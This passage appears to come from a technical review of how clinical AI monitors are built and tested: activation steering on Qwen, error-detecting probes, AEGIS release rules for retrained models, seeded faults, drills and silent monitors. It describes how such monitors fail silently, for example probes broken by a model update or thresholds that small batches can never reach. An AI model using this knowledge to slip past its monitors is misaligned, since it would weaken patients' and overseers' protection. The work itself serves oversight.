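- Activation patching adds a fixed direction to Qwen's activations at layer 22: *x*′ = *x* + *αv*. Here *v* has length 1 and points from the average missed hazard to the average detected one, and *α* is the strength.
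- The truthfulness separator vector is almost the same edit, made at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

| Method, at its best setting | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (physician-written cases only) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

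Overwriting random concepts corrected 26 hazard detections and disrupted 29, so concept steering did no better than random interference. At strength 1, the last two methods disrupted as many detections as they corrected. The best result raised Qwen's sensitivity only from 45% to 56%.

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen knows and what it does. That figure subtracts a sensitivity from an AUROC, which are different measures. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison: 96% for the probe and 70% for the answers. The probe made 15 errors in 400 cases, so even if all of them were missed hazards, it found at least 129 of the 144, or 90%. The gap is therefore large on a common measure too, but its meaning is less clear:

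- Most hazards came from the physician and most harmless cases from real patients. A detector that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so it may have relied heavily on wording.
- The phrase list missed some good answers, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better list raised Qwen's sensitivity to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards were probably not misses.
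- The researchers calculated the steering directions from the same hazards on which they tested them, which may flatter the results.
- They ran no random comparison at strength 10. At strength 5, the separator vector did better than a random direction, with a net gain of 10 cases against a net loss of 6.
- They reported no results for steering on harmless cases, so the method may also have produced more false alarms.

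A probe can also detect a faulty input without showing whether the answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small language models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by changing its unit. Probes detected the wrong value with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model versions, and above 0.91 for kinds of error they weren't trained on. But the same probes scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong answer on a problem the model otherwise got right.

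The researchers had trained these probes to detect errors in the input, so a probe trained on failed answers might do better. The models also solved fewer than a third of the problems even when no error was planted, so there were few correct answers that a planted error could make wrong.

They then let the probe's alarms trigger a correction. The table gives the results for 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B.

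| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Generate four continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

Redoing the step worked best for wrong units. Among 16 problems, it corrected 7 answers and made 1 correct answer wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing among continuations corrected 4 answers and made none wrong, but interventions of this kind increased computation roughly tenfold.

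Automatic correction also acts on false alarms. The hospital monitor described earlier raises 18 true alarms and 99 false ones a day. If a correction fixes 24% of wrong answers and breaks 6% of right ones, as the best triage method did, it will fix about 4 errors a day and create about 6. The 6% comes from detected hazards, so the rate for routine cases could be higher or lower. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to send doubtful cases to a person instead, which is the better use of it on this evidence.

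### Releasing a retrained model

A retrained model may be worse than the one it replaces. AEGIS, the framework from Afdideh and colleagues, applies fixed rules to each new version. It tests the version on a set of patients that nobody uses for training. In the sepsis example, the first rule that applies decides:

1. Reject the model if its sensitivity is below 65%.
2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 66%, its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis that it correctly clears) is below 60%, or its sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved model.
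3. Approve it with extra monitoring if 30% to 70% of 34 tracked inputs have shifted in the newest batch of patients, or if measures such as fairness are poor.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm covers the model already in use. It sounds if that model's sensitivity on the newest batch is below 65% or has fallen 2 to 3 points below its result on the fixed test set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. If the alarm sounds and the new model has been approved, the hospital has a reason to release it soon. If the new model has been rejected, the hospital has no safe replacement and needs its fallback.

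Afdideh and colleagues ran 11 rounds of retraining on public intensive-care records. They call all the thresholds illustrative.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Inputs shifted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Same hospital | 72–75% | 0% | Approve |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 81% | 41% | Approve with extra monitoring |
| 7 | Same hospital | 70% | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records, all tracked inputs multiplied by 5 and shifted | 70% | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
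| 9 | Same hospital | 82% | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted inputs and labels | 43% | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce these results, so the test checks AEGIS's logic, not how well it detects natural faults. In round 8, which resembles a units error, the model's sensitivity was 2.6 points below that of the first approved model. Rule 2 should have sent the model for review, but AEGIS approved it, apparently because another provision overrides that check.

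The drift rules also have a gap. If 50% of inputs shift, the model gets extra monitoring, but if 80% shift, it can get full approval without a drift alarm. Afdideh and colleagues describe the range from 70% to 90% as a deliberate buffer. The sepsis test also added every batch, including the corrupted records, to the training data whatever the decision. A hospital should keep such records out until someone has repaired them.

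A second test used brain-tumour scans, and AEGIS could only approve or reject each version. It rejected any version that scored below the last released one on the same 200 patients. The score measured overlap with experts' outlines of the tumour, where 1 is perfect. The round 7 version scored 0.742, and AEGIS rejected the next five, which scored 0.698 to 0.723. Scores varied so much between patients that chance may explain part of these differences. Allowing a drop of 0.019 per release would have approved all five, but the score would have fallen by 0.044 in total. A hospital that allows such drops also needs a fixed minimum score.

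### Testing a monitor before launch

The hospital can first run the monitor silently, on live cases but without showing its alarms to clinicians. This gives a realistic count of alarms per day, exposes late or missing data, and keeps the alarms from affecting outcomes. *ClinGuard* includes the same step, called "shadow mode", for updates. Staff need to agree beforehand what to do if a silent alarm reveals a patient in danger.

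Real failures may be too rare to test the monitor's sensitivity quickly, so the maintainer can plant faults in copies of past cases. These seeded faults could include a wrong unit, an eight-hour-old result, a deleted field or a false statement in the notes. Each fault should enter at the start of the decision pathway, for example in the laboratory's message. If the maintainer changes only the number that reaches the model, the test skips the conversion code that caused the lactate incident.

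The earlier sample-size calculation for alarm thresholds also works for sensitivity. If the monitor catches 29 out of 29 independent seeded faults, the hospital can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such faults. If it catches 59 out of 59, the hospital can be equally confident that it catches at least 95%. Neither result applies to kinds of fault that nobody seeded. The maintainer can get some idea of how well the monitor catches those by leaving one kind of fault out while building the monitor and then testing on it, as Goel and colleagues did.

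A model judge needs the same testing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used such judges. In 13 of them, no human expert had validated the judge, and the others used a median of three experts.

Replaying past incidents measures how soon the monitor would have raised an alarm. The maintainer has to supply each record at the point in the replay when it originally became available. For example, if a laboratory result was confirmed on Friday, the monitor must not use it to detect a fault on the Tuesday before. The test is also too easy if the developers used the same incident to choose the monitor's settings.

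### Retesting after an update

A model update can make a monitor outdated. A probe is especially vulnerable because its weights were fitted to one version's activations. In the earlier example, a probe with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1 gave a probability of 82% for activations of 1.5 and 0.5. Suppose a new version stores the same information in the opposite order, as 0.5 and 1.5. The score becomes 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, and the probability falls to 18% with no error message, although the case and the model's answer are the same.

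Small updates may change the activations much less than this, but the maintainer can only find out by testing. The class averages used in a Mahalanobis distance, the trusted set of a mechanistic monitor and any alarm threshold also depend on the model version. A sensible safeguard is to record which model version each monitor was tested with and block any other combination. After each update, the maintainer reruns the seeded faults and a set of sound cases, then recalibrates the threshold if necessary. The maintainer also repeats these tests after changing the monitor itself or the language model behind it.

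Regulators have not settled how to test a monitor. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, the FDA suggests in a 2026 discussion paper that developers could benchmark modified devices again, and asks how developers should evaluate a machine that supervises another.

### Drills with operators

A monitor can pass all these tests and still fail to protect patients. If it catches 90% of failures, nurses notice 80% of its alarms, and a doctor acts in time on 70% of those, about half of the failures get a timely response (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50). A monitor that caught every failure would raise this only to 56%.

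In a drill, the hospital sends a seeded fault through a simulated patient's record and times each step until someone takes the right action. It should run some drills at night, when fewer people can authorise a response. The simulated record must be clearly separate from real patients' records, so that nobody receives treatment because of it. Too many drills would add to the false alarms that staff already face.

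Some drills should include wrong advice without an alarm, to test whether operators notice the error themselves. In others, staff should practise the rollback or work without the system for an hour. A rollback drill can show, for example, that the old version can no longer read the laboratory's messages and so would not work as a fallback.

### A monitor that never raises an alarm

When a monitor raises no alarms for a long time, the system may be working well, but the monitor may also have lost its data, been switched off or been given a threshold that the data cannot reach. The expected number of alarms helps to show whether the monitor is still working. A monitor that normally raises 38 alarms a day, most of them false, has almost certainly failed if it raises none. A working monitor that averages one alarm a month would, by chance, raise none in a three-month period about 5% of the time.

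Afdideh and colleagues provide an example of an unreachable threshold. They tested whether AEGIS's drift score could detect batches of real patients from a different hospital.

| Patients per batch | AUROC | Batches detected at the 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |

The score is the share of inputs with a statistically significant shift, and small batches rarely give significant results. In batches of 100 patients, the average score was 15% for the other hospital and 0.1% for the original one. The score separated the two hospitals perfectly, but a clinic that checked 100 patients at a time would never have received an alarm. The clinic would need a lower threshold or larger batches.

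The maintainer can check for all of these faults by running a test record that contains one seeded fault every day. If no alarm follows, the monitor needs repair.
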